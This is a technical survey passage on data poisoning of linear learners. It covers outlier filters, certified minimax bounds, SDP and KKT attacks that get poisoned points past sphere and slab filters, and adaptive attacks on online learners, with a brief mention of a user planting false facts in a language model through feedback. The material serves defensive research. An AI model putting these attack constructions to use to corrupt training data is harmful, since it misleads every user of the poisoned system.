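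Xu, Chen and Huang (2026), in *Wasserstein Filtering*, clean the data before training by discarding a fixed fraction of rows. They choose these so that the remaining rows are as far as possible in Wasserstein distance from the full contaminated set. This choice is NP-hard, so they let each row keep a fractional weight, which makes the feasible set convex. The problem is still nonconvex because it maximizes a convex function. Such a function reaches its maximum at a corner of the feasible set, and the corners are the original all-or-nothing choices. The relaxation is therefore exact, but its global optimum is just as hard to find. In practice they run gradient methods on approximations of the distance. They prove that the ideal filter has the best possible error rate when the clean distribution has bounded covariance and each corrupted row is either far from the clean data or nearly indistinguishable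 from them.

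## Injected points that must pass a fixed outlier filter

An adversary who adds new rows instead of shifting existing ones can place them anywhere, and a single distant point can sometimes change a linear model by any amount. A certificate therefore needs a limit on where the new points can go. Steinhardt and colleagues take this limit from the learner's defence, a filter that discards outliers before training.

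The clean dataset D_c has n points, and the adversary adds a set D_p of εn more, so ε here is the ratio of poisoned to clean points. Let F be the set of points (x, y) that pass the filter. The learner discards everything outside F and fits a linear support vector machine by minimizing the hinge loss over models with ‖θ‖ ≤ ρ. The adversary knows the clean data, the filter and the training method, and wants a high loss on test data.

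A fixed filter is one that the poison cannot influence. One example is a rule that documents may contain only words from an approved list. Another is an oracle filter, which uses the true average of each class. Nobody could deploy an oracle filter, but it is a useful test because the adversary cannot attack it the way it could attack a filter computed from poisoned data.

### The sphere and slab filters

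Let μ_y be the average feature vector, or centroid, of the class with label y, and μ_−y the centroid of the other class. A point (x, y) passes the sphere filter if

‖x − μ_y‖ ≤ r_y,

and it passes the slab filter if

|(x − μ_y)ᵀ(μ_y − μ_−y)| ≤ s_y.

The sphere filter discards points that are far from the centroid of their labelled class in any direction. The slab filter measures distance only along the line between the two centroids. Steinhardt and colleagues used both together and set the thresholds at the 70th percentile of the clean data.

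With the sphere filter alone, the worst point for a model θ has a closed form. The adversary wants a small margin yθᵀx, and the smallest margin inside the sphere is yθᵀμ_y − r_y‖θ‖. The radius therefore acts as a penalty on ‖θ‖, much like a budget on shifts. But r_y has to be large when there are thousands of features, because clean points then scatter far from their centroid in directions unrelated to the label. A sphere wide enough to keep most of them may also admit a poisoned point beyond the opposite centroid. The slab filter rules out such points. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) attacked a classifier of dog and fish images with 1% poison, and the test error reached 8% without a slab filter and 5% with one.

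### From the test loss to the minimax loss

Let θ̂ be the model that the learner ends up with, and θ̃ the model they would get if the filter kept every clean point. Steinhardt and colleagues bound the test loss through this chain:

test loss of θ̂
≈ (1/n) L(θ̂; D_c)
≤ (1/n) L(θ̂; D_c ∪ (D_p ∩ F))
≈ (1/n) L(θ̃; D_c ∪ (D_p ∩ F))
≤ M,

where M = max over D_p ⊆ F of min over θ of (1/n) L(θ; D_c ∪ D_p).

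The minimax loss M is the highest training loss that an adversary can force with points that pass the filter. Both inequalities always hold, the first because the hinge loss is never negative and the second because θ̃ minimizes the training loss on one of the datasets that M ranges over. The two approximations are assumptions, so M is a certificate for the test loss only if they are accurate.

Replacing the test loss with the training loss is safe if no permitted model does much better on the training data than on new data. Steinhardt and colleagues cite a bound of ρR(√(4/n) + √(log(1/δ)/2n)) on this difference, which holds with probability 1 − δ if no feature vector is longer than R. A low clean loss requires ρR to be close to 1 or higher, because otherwise no point can reach a margin of 1. At 95% confidence, the bound is then at least about 0.03 for a dataset of 13,007 handwritten digits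 and 0.08 for Dogfish, a dataset of dog and fish images with 1,800 training examples. These values are large relative to the certified losses for the two datasets, which are 0.07 and 0.10.

The actual difference can be much larger. In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested an attack on Dogfish that had access to the test images, with 3% poison and no outlier filter. The poisoned model misclassified 31.8% of the test images but only 6.5% of the clean training images.

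The other approximation assumes that discarding clean outliers barely changes the model. This is a strong assumption when each filter discards 30% of the clean points. With a fixed filter, one can avoid this assumption by replacing D_c in the definition of M with the clean points that pass the filter, but the certificate then covers only the loss on those points.

### Why one worst point is enough

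In M the learner retrains after seeing the poison. Letting the adversary move last gives the upper bound M ≤ min over θ of U(θ), with

U(θ) = (1/n) L(θ; D_c) + ε · max over (x, y) in F of ℓ(θ; x, y),

where ℓ is the loss on one point. The second term needs only one point because each poisoned point adds its own term to the loss, so against a fixed θ the adversary repeats the worst one. Finding it is easy for the sphere and slab filters. The hinge loss is highest where yθᵀx is lowest, so a solver minimizes a linear function over the part of the sphere inside the slab, once for each label, and keeps the worse result. U is convex in θ, and U(θ) is a valid upper bound on M for every θ.

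If the learner retrains, the adversary may need to place points at two locations, one per class. Koh and colleagues prove that two are always enough for support vector machines and logistic regression if the filter's set is convex for each class and fractional copies are allowed. The adversary can then produce any model they could have produced with points at more locations, without using more points. For the hinge loss, this works because only points with a margin of at most 1 pull on the model, each in the direction yx. Replacing all such points in one class with copies of their average leaves the total pull unchanged. The average also has a margin of at most 1, and it passes the filter because the set is convex. Fractional copies are needed because a point with a margin of exactly 1 can pull with partial strength.

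### One algorithm for the bound and the attack

Steinhardt and colleagues minimize U with an online learning algorithm, which updates a model round by round as new losses arrive. In round t, the algorithm finds the worst point (xₜ, yₜ) for the current model θₜ and records U(θₜ). It then takes a gradient step to reduce

fₜ(θ) = (1/n) L(θ; D_c) + εℓ(θ; xₜ, yₜ),

and rescales θ if its length would exceed ρ. After T = εn rounds, the lowest recorded value, U*, is the upper bound on M, and the T worst points form a poisoned dataset.

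The regret of the algorithm is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight:

Regret(T) = Σfₜ(θₜ) − min over θ of Σfₜ(θ).

Because (xₜ, yₜ) is the worst point for θₜ, each fₜ(θₜ) equals U(θₜ), and the average of these values is at least U*. In the average of the fₜ, each poisoned point has weight ε/T = 1/n, the same as a clean point. The minimum of that average is therefore the training loss after the learner retrains on the poisoned dataset, which cannot exceed M. Dividing the regret by T gives

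U* − Regret(T)/T ≤ training loss under the attack ≤ M ≤ U*.

With a suitable step size, the average regret falls at least as fast as 1/√T, up to a constant, and in many cases like log(T)/T. Reversing the order of play therefore makes almost no difference when the adversary adds many points. This works because a mixture of two attacks is another attack, whose loss for any fixed model is the average of their losses.

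This argument fails if a poisoned point also changes the loss on other points. *Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions* (2026) bounds attacks on learned indexes, database structures that use a regression to predict a key's position in sorted order. Inserting a key into such an index also shifts the position of every larger key. The paper attributes the looseness of its bound to swapping the minimum and the maximum and to letting the adversary insert the same key more than once.

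### A case where M is exact but the certificate is loose

Suppose there is a single feature, every clean point has yx = 1, the filter keeps points with |x| ≤ 1, and ε = 0.1. The worst point for a model θ has a hinge loss of 1 + |θ|, so

U(θ) = max(0, 1 − θ) + 0.1(1 + |θ|).

This falls until θ = 1, where it equals 0.2, and then rises. If the adversary puts every poisoned point at yx = −1, the learner also retrains to θ = 1, with a training loss of 0.2. This loss equals the upper bound, so M = 0.2 and the relaxation is exact for M.

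The loss on the clean points at θ = 1 is still 0, and the entire 0.2 comes from poisoned points that the model does not fit. While θ is below 1, raising it reduces the average clean loss at a rate of 1, and points that pass the filter can increase the training loss at a rate of at most 0.1. Under any attack, then, retraining never ends below θ = 1. The worst-case clean loss is therefore 0, and the certificate overstates it by 0.2.

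For any ε below 1, M is 2ε and the worst-case clean loss is still 0. At ε = 1, the adversary can make the training loss the same for every θ from −1 to 1. If ties go to the adversary, the clean loss then jumps to 2, which equals M.

Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023) find similar thresholds for standard classifiers in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*. Retraining can stop at a chosen θ only if the poison cancels the gradient of the clean loss there. In logistic regression, the inner product of θ with a single point's gradient is at least about −0.28. So if g is the average clean gradient at θ, no poison of any kind can produce θ when ε < θᵀg/0.28.

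Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, prove a lower bound on the number of poisoned points needed to reach a target model θ′. Without regularization, a bound of this kind follows from comparing θ′ with any other model θ. If θ′ has the lower loss on the combined data, the poison must make up for its higher loss on the clean data, so

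|D_p| ≥ [L(θ′; D_c) − L(θ; D_c)] / max over (x, y) in F of [ℓ(θ; x, y) − ℓ(θ′; x, y)]

whenever the denominator is positive. In the one-feature example, θ′ = 1/2 and θ = 1 give (n/2)/(1/2) = n, so the adversary would need as many poisoned points as there are clean ones.

Such thresholds could in principle give a tighter certificate than M because they account for the learner ignoring the poison. But each threshold applies to only one target model, and a certificate has to rule out every model with a high clean loss. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that checking a large set of targets may be computationally infeasible.

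### Results on images

Steinhardt and colleagues tested the oracle sphere and slab filters on Dogfish and on MNIST-1-7, a dataset of handwritten 1s and 7s. With ε = 0.3, the certified hinge loss was at most 0.1 on both. A misclassified point has a hinge loss of at least 1, so the average hinge loss bounds the error rate. The certified error rates were therefore 7% for MNIST-1-7 and 10% for Dogfish, while no attack they tried raised the test error above 4%.

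The online algorithm produced the strongest attack. Most of its points were close to a single spot on the edge of the set of points the filter accepts. Adding copies of clean points with their labels flipped did much less damage, and gradient ascent on the test loss seemed to get stuck in local optima.

M is much more informative here than in the one-feature example. Since U includes 0.3 times the loss of the worst point, a total of at most 0.1 means no point passing the filter has a loss above 1/3 under the certifying model. That model puts every permitted point on the correct side of its boundary, so a learner can fit the poison without losing much accuracy on the clean data. Steinhardt and colleagues found that the retrained model fit the poisoned points almost perfectly, except when ε was small. The loss on the clean data was then close to M.

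### Word counts and rounding

They also ran tests on two text datasets. Enron has 4,137 training emails, which the model classifies as spam or legitimate, and IMDB has 25,000 training reviews, which it classifies as positive or negative. Each feature counts how often one word occurs, so a valid poisoned point must have whole-number counts. Finding the worst such point means solving an integer quadratic program, which can be very slow.

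For the upper bound, Steinhardt and colleagues relaxed the counts to any nonnegative numbers, which keeps the certificate valid. For the attack on Enron, they used an integer solver to find approximately optimal documents. IMDB, with 89,527 features, was too large for the solver, so they rounded the relaxed solution at random. A count of 2.3, for example, becomes 3 with probability 0.3 and 2 otherwise.

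On IMDB, adding 3% poisoned data (750 reviews) raised the test error from 12% to 23%. On both text datasets, the upper bound was well above what the attack achieved. The relaxed counts and the imperfect search for whole-number attacks both contributed to this gap.

Relaxed counts can exaggerate the effect of an attack. In a simple example, the centroid is at zero, the sphere has radius 1, and each occurrence of any of 100 words lowers the margin by 1. A real document inside the sphere can contain only one of these words, once, so it lowers the margin by 1. The relaxed adversary can include a tenth of each word, which lowers the margin by 10 at the same distance from the centroid. With d such words, the relaxation exaggerates the effect by a factor of √d.

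Rounding then weakens the attack. It preserves each count on average, but it raises the expected squared length of the relaxed point from 1 to 10, so the resulting document usually fails the filter. According to Koh and colleagues, the 2017 attack allowed for this by using a stricter threshold when choosing points, which left the attacker fewer options. They instead limit the expected squared distance after rounding. For a single count x, the expected square is

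f(x) = max over k = 0, 1, 2, … of (2k + 1)x − k(k + 1),

which connects the squares of successive whole numbers with straight lines. A linear program can enforce this limit with one auxiliary variable per word, and its solutions tend to be nearly whole already.

The same constraint can tighten the upper bound. Since f(x) equals x² at whole numbers and exceeds it in between, the constraint keeps every real document that passes the sphere filter and excludes many fractional ones. In the 100-word calculation, it reduces the relaxed adversary's effect from 10 to 1. Koh and colleagues leave open how much their attack improvements, such as the decoy models described below, could also improve the certificates.

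These datasets would still be vulnerable even with better handling of word counts. Steinhardt and colleagues attribute the success of their IMDB attack to the many irrelevant words, which give the adversary more room inside the filter without moving the classes further apart.

### Stronger attacks

Maximizing M can produce points that the model never fits, as in the one-feature example. The training loss is then high, but the clean loss may stay low. A learner can also detect such points by training once, discarding the points with the highest losses, and training again. Against this defence, the 2017 attack raised the error on Enron only to 10.0%, even with the improved rounding.

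Koh and colleagues avoid this problem with decoy models, which have a high test error but a fairly low loss on the clean training data. They obtain decoys by training on the clean data plus test points with flipped labels. Their min-max attack runs the same online algorithm as before, but only adds points that have a low loss under the decoy, so that fitting these points moves the learned model towards the decoy.

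Their KKT attack, named after the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker optimality conditions, looks for poisoned points that make a decoy θ optimal for the learner. It uses one location for each class, x₊ and x₋, with ε₊n and ε₋n copies. Let g be the average gradient of the clean hinge loss at θ, and λ the learner's regularization weight. For a fixed split of ε into ε₊ and ε₋, the attack solves the convex problem

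minimize ‖g − ε₊x₊ + ε₋x₋ + λθ‖²
subject to θᵀx₊ ≤ 1, θᵀx₋ ≥ −1, and both points passing the filter.

If the minimum is zero, training on the poisoned data produces the decoy. The attack tries several splits and several decoys and keeps the most damaging result. Koh and colleagues also improved an older method, the influence attack, which uses gradient ascent on the test loss and estimates how the retrained model responds as each poisoned point moves. With 3% poison, the three attacks gave the following test errors:

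| Attack | Enron | IMDB | Time to reach 17% error on Enron |
|---|---|---|---|
| No poison | 2.9% | 11.9% | – |
| Influence | 18.3% | too slow to run | 286 minutes |
| KKT | 22.5% | 27.8% | 27 seconds |
| Min-max with decoys | 23.7% | 29.2% | 28 minutes |

These figures are not strict lower bounds for the 2017 problem, because the filters differ. Koh and colleagues computed their filters from the poisoned data, set them to discard 5% of each class instead of 30%, and tested five filters one at a time. The table shows the lowest error of the five. Some of the increase on IMDB from 23% to 29.2% may therefore come from looser filtering. But the attacks also improved. On Enron, an influence attack without the new rounding method, concentrated points or smoothed loss produced less than 10% error under the same filters.

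The certificate relies on the training and test losses being close. Stronger regularization brings them closer but makes it harder for the model to fit clean and poisoned points at once. In experiments on Enron, the test error under a sphere filter generally rose with regularization.

### Later tests of attacks and bounds

In their 2023 paper, Suya and colleagues compared the best available attacks with and without sphere and slab filters. On Enron, 3% poison raised the error from 2.9% to 34.8% without the filters and from 3.2% to 28.8% with them. On Dogfish, the filters cut the increase in error from 8.7 to 4.3 percentage points. On MNIST-1-7, where they used 10% poison because smaller amounts did little, the filters cut the increase from 7.7 to 1.0 points.

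They attribute the differences between datasets to how well the classes separate and how far a permitted point can lie from the rest along the direction the classifier uses. A hypothetical experiment on MNIST-1-7 isolated the effect of distance by letting poisoned pixels range from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, with the clean images unchanged. With 3% poison, the damage rose from 2.4 to 15.6 percentage points.

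They also minimized a version of U with no outlier filter, which limited each feature only to a fixed range and included the learner's regularization penalty. With 3% poison, the approximate upper bound on the error was 20.1% for MNIST-1-7, compared with 3.6% for the best attack. For Dogfish, the bound was 34.9%, compared with 8.7% for the best attack, though the 8.7% counts errors on training and test images together. With the oracle filters, the 2017 certificates were only 7% and 10% at 30% poison, so most of the certified protection comes from the filters rather than from the datasets alone.

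Suya and colleagues suspect that the true worst case is well below their upper bounds, because the hinge loss can greatly exceed the error rate, and maximizing it may widen the difference. Suboptimal attacks probably account for some of the gap too. On Enron, several attacks did less damage as the poisoned fraction rose, which cannot happen with an optimal attack under the mild conditions Suya and colleagues set out.

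## When the poison moves the outlier filter

Without an oracle, the learner has to estimate the class centroids from training data that may include poison, so the adversary can move the filter. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010) describes an attack that drags a detector's centre towards a target by adding points that the detector accepts. Steinhardt and colleagues analyse the same weakness in the sphere and slab filters. They replace the true centroid μ_y with μ̂_y, the average of all clean and poisoned points labelled y, and keep the thresholds r_y and s_y fixed.

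### Why one worst point is no longer enough

Repeating one worst point is the best attack on a given model only if the filter tests each point separately. When the filter's centroids depend on the poisoned points, each poisoned point affects which others pass, so even a point that the model fits perfectly can help the adversary.

Suppose there is one feature, the model is θ = 1, and 90% of the clean points have label +1 and centroid 1, while the rest have label −1 and centroid −1. Let ε = 0.3, with r = 10 and s = 1 for both classes. The best attack at a single location puts all the poison at about −7.6 with label +1, for an average hinge loss of 8.6. The adversary does better with 90% of the poison at −12, labelled +1, and 10% at −5.33, labelled −1, which raises the average loss to 11.7. Both centroids then move to −2. Their difference is zero, so every point's slab score is zero. The points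 at −5.33 have no loss, but they move the negative centroid so that the points at −12 pass the slab filter.

The set of permitted poison distributions is also nonconvex. Suppose a single class has clean centroid 0 and a sphere filter of radius 1, again with ε = 0.3. If all the poison is at 1.3, the centroid moves to 0.3 and the poison just passes. By symmetry, it also passes if all of it is at −1.3. If half the poison is at each location, the centroid stays at 0 and all the poison fails.

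Letting the adversary move last still gives an upper bound on the minimax loss M, and this bound is still convex in θ. But the online algorithm's guarantee relied on combining the worst points from every round into one attack, and that mixture may no longer pass the filter. Steinhardt and colleagues instead draw εn points from each round's worst distribution and keep the most damaging of the resulting datasets, though the loss it causes is not guaranteed to come close to the upper bound.

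The analysis also requires every poisoned point to pass the filter. With a fixed filter, this requirement doesn't limit the adversary, because discarded points have no effect. When the poisoned data also determine the centroid, a point moves the centroid before the filter discards it, so the adversary could sacrifice a few very distant points to let others through. Koh and colleagues argue that a distant point cannot move the centroid arbitrarily because the sphere filter would discard it, but this is true only if the learner then recomputes the centroid. A learner who keeps recomputing and discarding until every remaining point passes satisfies the requirement.

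### Merging the poison into four points

To bound the loss for a fixed θ, Steinhardt and colleagues first replace the εn poisoned points with a probability distribution π, whose weights need not be multiples of 1/(εn). This relaxation gives

Ũ(θ) = (1/n) L(θ; D_c) + ε · max over π of E_π[ℓ(θ; x, y)],

where every point with positive weight must pass the filter that π produces.

Suppose that π includes two points x₁ and x₂ in the same class, with weights w₁ and w₂, and that both have positive loss. We can replace them with their weighted average, (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)/(w₁ + w₂), with weight w₁ + w₂. The class centroid does not move, so the filter does not change. The new point passes the filter because, for fixed centroids, the points that pass form a convex set. The total loss also stays the same because the hinge loss is linear wherever it is positive.

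Two points with zero loss merge in the same way. Merging a zero-loss point with a positive-loss point could reduce the total loss, so merging stops at two points per class, or four in total. Steinhardt and colleagues merge points at their midpoint, which preserves the centroid only when the two weights are equal. The conclusion still holds with the weighted average instead.

### The 7×7 semidefinite program

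Let a₊ and a₋ be the points with positive loss in the two classes, with weights α₊ and α₋, and let b₊ and b₋ be the points with zero loss, with weights β₊ and β₋. If p_y is the share of the clean points labelled y, the centroid of class y is

μ̂_y = (p_y μ_y + εα_y a_y + εβ_y b_y) / (p_y + εα_y + εβ_y).

The paper's version of this formula omits ε, which is correct only if the four weights add up to ε instead of 1.

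The formula multiplies unknown weights by unknown points. Once the weights are fixed, each μ̂_y is a combination of the vectors with known coefficients, and the adversary's problem is

maximize α₊(1 − θᵀa₊) + α₋(1 + θᵀa₋)

subject to the following constraints for each label y, with x equal to a_y and to b_y:

‖x − μ̂_y‖² ≤ r_y²
|(x − μ̂_y)ᵀ(μ̂_y − μ̂_−y)| ≤ s_y
yθᵀa_y ≤ 1 and yθᵀb_y ≥ 1.

Multiplying out the squares and products leaves only inner products among seven vectors: a₊, a₋, b₊, b₋, μ₊, μ₋ and θ. The objective and all the constraints are therefore linear in the 7×7 matrix G of these inner products. The inner products among μ₊, μ₋ and θ are known constants. Requiring G ⪰ 0 and dropping the limit on its rank turns the problem into an SDP.

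The constraints on the last line are unnecessary. If a point violates them, the objective understates its loss, so removing them cannot push the maximum over all weights above the true value. Removing them also avoids a problem at θ = 0, where the online algorithm starts and no point can satisfy yθᵀb_y ≥ 1.

### Recovering the points

For fixed weights, the SDP is exact if four actual points have the inner products in G. To find them, write G = [P, Q; Qᵀ, R], where P covers the four poisoned points and R covers the known vectors, which are the columns of K = [μ₊, μ₋, θ]. The recovered points are the columns of

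X = VA + KB, with B = R†Qᵀ and AᵀA = P − QR†Qᵀ.

Here R† is the pseudoinverse of R, which equals R⁻¹ if the three known vectors are linearly independent. The matrix P − QR†Qᵀ is a Schur complement of G, so it has no negative eigenvalues and a suitable A exists. Steinhardt and colleagues state that the four columns of V must be orthogonal to the known vectors, but the columns must also have unit length and be orthogonal to each other.

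Then KᵀX = RB = Qᵀ, and XᵀX = AᵀA + BᵀRB = P. The recovered points have the inner products in G, so they pass the filter and achieve the SDP's value. The known vectors span at most three dimensions and V needs four more, so seven dimensions are enough. MNIST-1-7 has 784 features and Dogfish has 2,048, so dropping the rank constraint does not change the optimal value for either dataset.

The SDP does not require a poisoned image to have pixel values between 0 and 1, because individual pixels are not inner products of the seven vectors. Ignoring the pixel limits can only raise the upper bound, but the recovered points may not be valid images. Suya and colleagues list invalid poisoned points among the shortcomings of the 2017 and 2018 experiments.

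### The search over weights

The four weights add up to 1, so only three are free. Steinhardt and colleagues sample the weights at random, solve an SDP for each sample, and keep the highest value. If the samples miss the best weights, the result is below the true Ũ(θ), so the reported upper bound is approximate, not a strict certificate.

A grid search could make the bound rigorous. Steps of 0.05 give 1,771 combinations of weights, and any set of four weights differs from the nearest combination by at most 0.1 in total. Switching to that combination moves the centroid of class y by at most 0.1εr_y/p_y, which is 6% of the radius if ε = 0.3 and the classes are equally large. One could then get a true upper bound by solving the SDP at every grid point, loosening the thresholds to allow for these shifts and adding a small margin for the change in average loss. Only the final model would need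 this, because Ũ(θ) bounds M for every θ. Koh and colleagues did not pursue the SDP in their follow-up, and none of the later work described below makes the search rigorous.

### Results with 30% and 5% poison

With ε = 0.3, the attack raised the test error on MNIST-1-7 from 1% to 40% and the hinge loss from 0.03 to 0.69. On Dogfish, the error rose from 1% to 22% and the hinge loss from 0.05 to 0.59. No attack had raised the error above 4% on either dataset when the filter used the true centroids. The 40% and 22% figures are the measured effects of particular attacks, so they do not depend on how well the search over weights worked.

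MNIST-1-7 remained safe with up to 5% poison. The highest training loss was 0.12, which would limit the error rate to 12%. The results for Dogfish were similar. This conclusion depends on the search over weights and on the assumptions that connect M to the test loss.

In the attack on MNIST-1-7, almost all the poison was at one point, far beyond the centroid of the opposite class. A slab filter built on the clean centroids would have discarded it, but the poison shifted its own class's centroid, which rotated the slab so that the filter kept the poison.

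For example, suppose the data has two features and the clean classes are equally large, with centroids (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the thresholds are r = 2.5 and s = 1. The clean slab filter keeps a positive point only if its first feature is between 0.5 and 1.5. An adversary with ε = 0.3 puts all the poison at (−2, √7) with label +1, which pulls the positive centroid to about (−0.13, 0.99). The line between the centroids, which was horizontal, now slopes at 49 degrees. The poison's displacement from its new centroid is perpendicular to this line, so its slab score is 0, compared with 6 under the clean filter. Its distance from the centroid also falls from 4 to 2.5, so it just passes the sphere filter. The poison also moves the centroids closer together, which widens the slab.

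The learner has to rely on the second feature to fit this poison. Suppose each clean point's first feature equals its label, 1 or −1, and its second feature is Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1. If the learner keeps all the clean points and fits a linear classifier without an intercept, the poison raises the clean error from 0 to 13%.

In this example, the rotated filter would discard 31% of the clean points, compared with 1% before the attack. It is therefore harder to justify assuming that filtering barely changes the clean data when the adversary can move the filter. Koh and colleagues note that an attacker could deliberately make a filter discard useful clean points, though their own attacks do not try to do this.

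A small amount of poison cannot move the centroids far. By the definition of the centroid, p_y(μ̂_y − μ_y) equals ε times the weighted sum of x − μ̂_y over the poisoned points in class y. If these points all pass the sphere filter, the centroid moves by at most εr_y/p_y. For equally large classes, this bound is 10% of the radius at ε = 0.05 and 60% at ε = 0.3. How far such a shift rotates the slab depends on the ratio of the radius to the distance between the centroids.

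### Attacks without the SDP

Koh and colleagues replaced the SDP with a simpler method that alternates between improving the poison for a fixed filter and recomputing the filter. On MNIST-1-7 with ε = 0.3, their influence attack raised the test error by 7.5 percentage points with this method and by 1.1 points without recomputing the filter. The SDP attack had raised it by 39 points. Koh and colleagues suggest that their step sizes or starting points may have been poor, or that gradient methods may work less well with this much poison. They also kept pixel values between 0 and 1, which could explain part of the difference.

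At ε = 0.03, recomputing the filter added only a few percentage points to the error on Enron. Koh and colleagues concluded that the centroids barely move at such low levels of poison, and computed the filter from clean data when designing their other attacks.

### Filters that resist the poison

One way to prevent these attacks is to keep poison out of the data used to build the filter, so that the filter is fixed again. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) computes the sphere and slab filters from an initial dataset that the adversary cannot alter. *Mixed Strategy Game Model Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) centres its sphere on the original data's centroid and assumes that the defender has a good method for finding it.

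In *Sever*, Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018) consider the 2017 filter brittle in high dimensions and look for outliers in the gradients instead of the features. Their algorithm trains a model, computes each point's loss gradient at the trained parameters, and finds the direction in which these gradients vary most. It discards points whose gradients lie far from the average in that direction, retrains, and repeats until the variance is low enough. Poison that pulls the model strongly in one direction increases the gradient variance in that direction, which makes the poison easier to detect.

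If an adversary replaces a fraction ε of the training points and the clean gradients have variance at most σ² in every direction, the algorithm ends near a stationary point of the true loss with probability at least 9/10. The slope there is at most a constant times σ√ε, plus the learner's own optimization error, a bound that does not grow with the number of features. On Enron with 1% poison, the algorithm's test error was 7.4%, compared with 13.4% to 20.5% for other filters and 3% without poison. The constant is unspecified, so the guarantee does not give a numerical certificate for a dataset such as Enron.

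Shen (2024), in *Efficient PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate*, uses convex optimization to choose the filter itself. The learner gives each training point a weight qᵢ between 0 and 1 so that, for every unit vector w,

(1/n) Σqᵢ(wᵀxᵢ)² ≤ σ̄²,

where σ̄² is a chosen limit. This is the same as requiring σ̄²I − (1/n)Σqᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ ⪰ 0, which is linear in the weights. *Attribute-Efficient PAC Learning of Sparse Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (2025) also finds its weights with an SDP, for models that use only a few features. In both methods the learner then minimizes the weighted hinge loss.

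If each incoming point is poisoned with probability η, about ηn of the n training points are poisoned. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then bounds the sum of qᵢ|wᵀxᵢ| over the poisoned points by about nσ̄√η. This limits the poison's effect on the gradient of the hinge loss, wherever the adversary puts the points and however they influence the weights qᵢ. Shen proves that the method can reach any target error rate below 2/3 when η is at most 2⁻³², or about one point in 4.3 billion. The proof also requires a margin between the clean classes and features drawn from a mixture of log-concave distributions, such as Gaussians.

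Li (2026), in *Sum-of-Squares Degree Barriers for the Reweighted-Hinge Method in Robust Halfspace Learning*, attributes the low tolerance to checking only variances. In Li's example, the clean data include two small clusters on opposite sides of the centre, each at a distance of σ/√η, and the adversary adds ηn points at the same locations. The added points fit within the variance limit, and a filter that checks only variances cannot distinguish them from the clean points there. The added points' expected effect on the gradient therefore stays on the order of nσ√η.

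A limit on fourth moments would expose this attack. More generally, Li shows that limiting moments of order 2t reduces the bound on the poison's effect from order √η to order η^(1−1/(2t)), for a fixed t. The running time grows as n^O(t), and the poison rate the method can tolerate never exceeds a limit set by how densely the clean points cluster. Li's lower bounds apply only to certificates that use low-order moments, so other algorithms might do better.

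## An adaptive adversary against online mean estimation

When a model keeps learning after its release, an adversary can watch how it responds to each poisoned point before choosing the next. Systems trained on user feedback are an obvious target. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes how a single user can plant false facts in a language model for all its users, using only prompts and upvotes or downvotes.

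Researchers studied such attacks before they studied certificates against them. *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (2018) found that attacks planned around the order in which data arrive do much more damage than attacks that ignore it. *Online Data Poisoning Attack* (2019) treated the attack as a control problem in which the adversary steers the model. Its attackers did not know the distribution of the clean data in advance, but they performed almost as well as a clairvoyant attacker who did.

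Bose and colleagues derive what they believe are the first certificates against an adversary who adapts in this way. In their simplest case, a learner estimates the mean of a stream of points. The certificate for this case is a small SDP, and in one dimension we can see exactly where it loses precision.

### The adversary's decision problem

At step t the learner has parameters θₜ, receives a point zₜ, and updates to θₜ₊₁ = F(θₜ, zₜ). With probability ε the adversary supplies the point, as when a small fraction of a large population of users is malicious, and otherwise it comes from the clean distribution. The adversary sees all the parameters up to time t and may choose any point z in a feasible set 𝒜. They want a high average loss over a long run:

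lim (1/T) Σ E[loss(θₜ)] as T → ∞.

Bose and colleagues let the attacker see the parameters, though few real attackers can, because a certificate should cover the best-informed attacker and because an attacker can sometimes infer parameters from a model's predictions. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) also assumes an adversary who knows the current model, but this adversary perturbs the datasets of whole tasks, within a limit on the expected squared size of the perturbation.

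This is a Markov decision process, a problem in which someone repeatedly picks an action and the next state depends only on the current state, that action and chance. The state is θ, the action is z, and the reward is the loss. Knowing past parameters doesn't help an adversary who knows the current ones, so the adversary loses nothing by following a fixed rule that maps θ to z.

Under such a rule, the parameters usually settle into a stationary distribution, which one more update leaves unchanged. Let γ be the joint distribution of θ and z in this regime, so that γ records how often the adversary plays each z at each θ. The long-run loss is the average of loss(θ) under γ. The adversary's problem is then

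maximize E[loss(θ)] over joint distributions γ of (θ, z)
subject to: θ′ has the same distribution as θ,

where θ′ is the parameter vector after one update from (θ, z). Both the objective and the constraint are linear in γ, so this is a linear program, although it has infinitely many variables and one constraint for every possible value of θ′. Bose and colleagues write it with separate variables for the distribution of θ and the adversary's rule, which the constraint multiplies together. Using the joint distribution, as *On Linear Programming for Constrained and Unconstrained Average-Cost Markov Decision Processes* (2019) does for general decision processes, removes the product without changing the problem.

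### A bound from any function λ

The dual needs one multiplier for each constraint, which makes it a function λ(θ) on the parameter space. The resulting bound on the adversary's long-run loss is

c(λ) = sup over θ and z in 𝒜 of E[λ(θ′)] + loss(θ) − λ(θ).

The expectation is over whether the point is poisoned, the clean data and any randomness in the update. The supremum treats θ as if the adversary could choose it freely, and considers only one step.

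A short proof avoids the linear program altogether. By the definition of c(λ), whatever the adversary does at step t,

E[loss(θₜ)] ≤ c(λ) + E[λ(θₜ)] − E[λ(θₜ₊₁)].

Adding these inequalities for t = 1, …, T cancels every λ term except the first and the last:

Σ E[loss(θₜ)] ≤ T·c(λ) + E[λ(θ₁)] − E[λ(θ_{T+1})].

If λ is bounded below, dividing by T makes the last two terms vanish as T grows, leaving c(λ). Bose and colleagues instead prove the bound for a bounded parameter space, using the Lagrangian of the linear program. The direct argument also works for unbounded parameters, does not need a stationary distribution, and bounds the average loss over a finite run.

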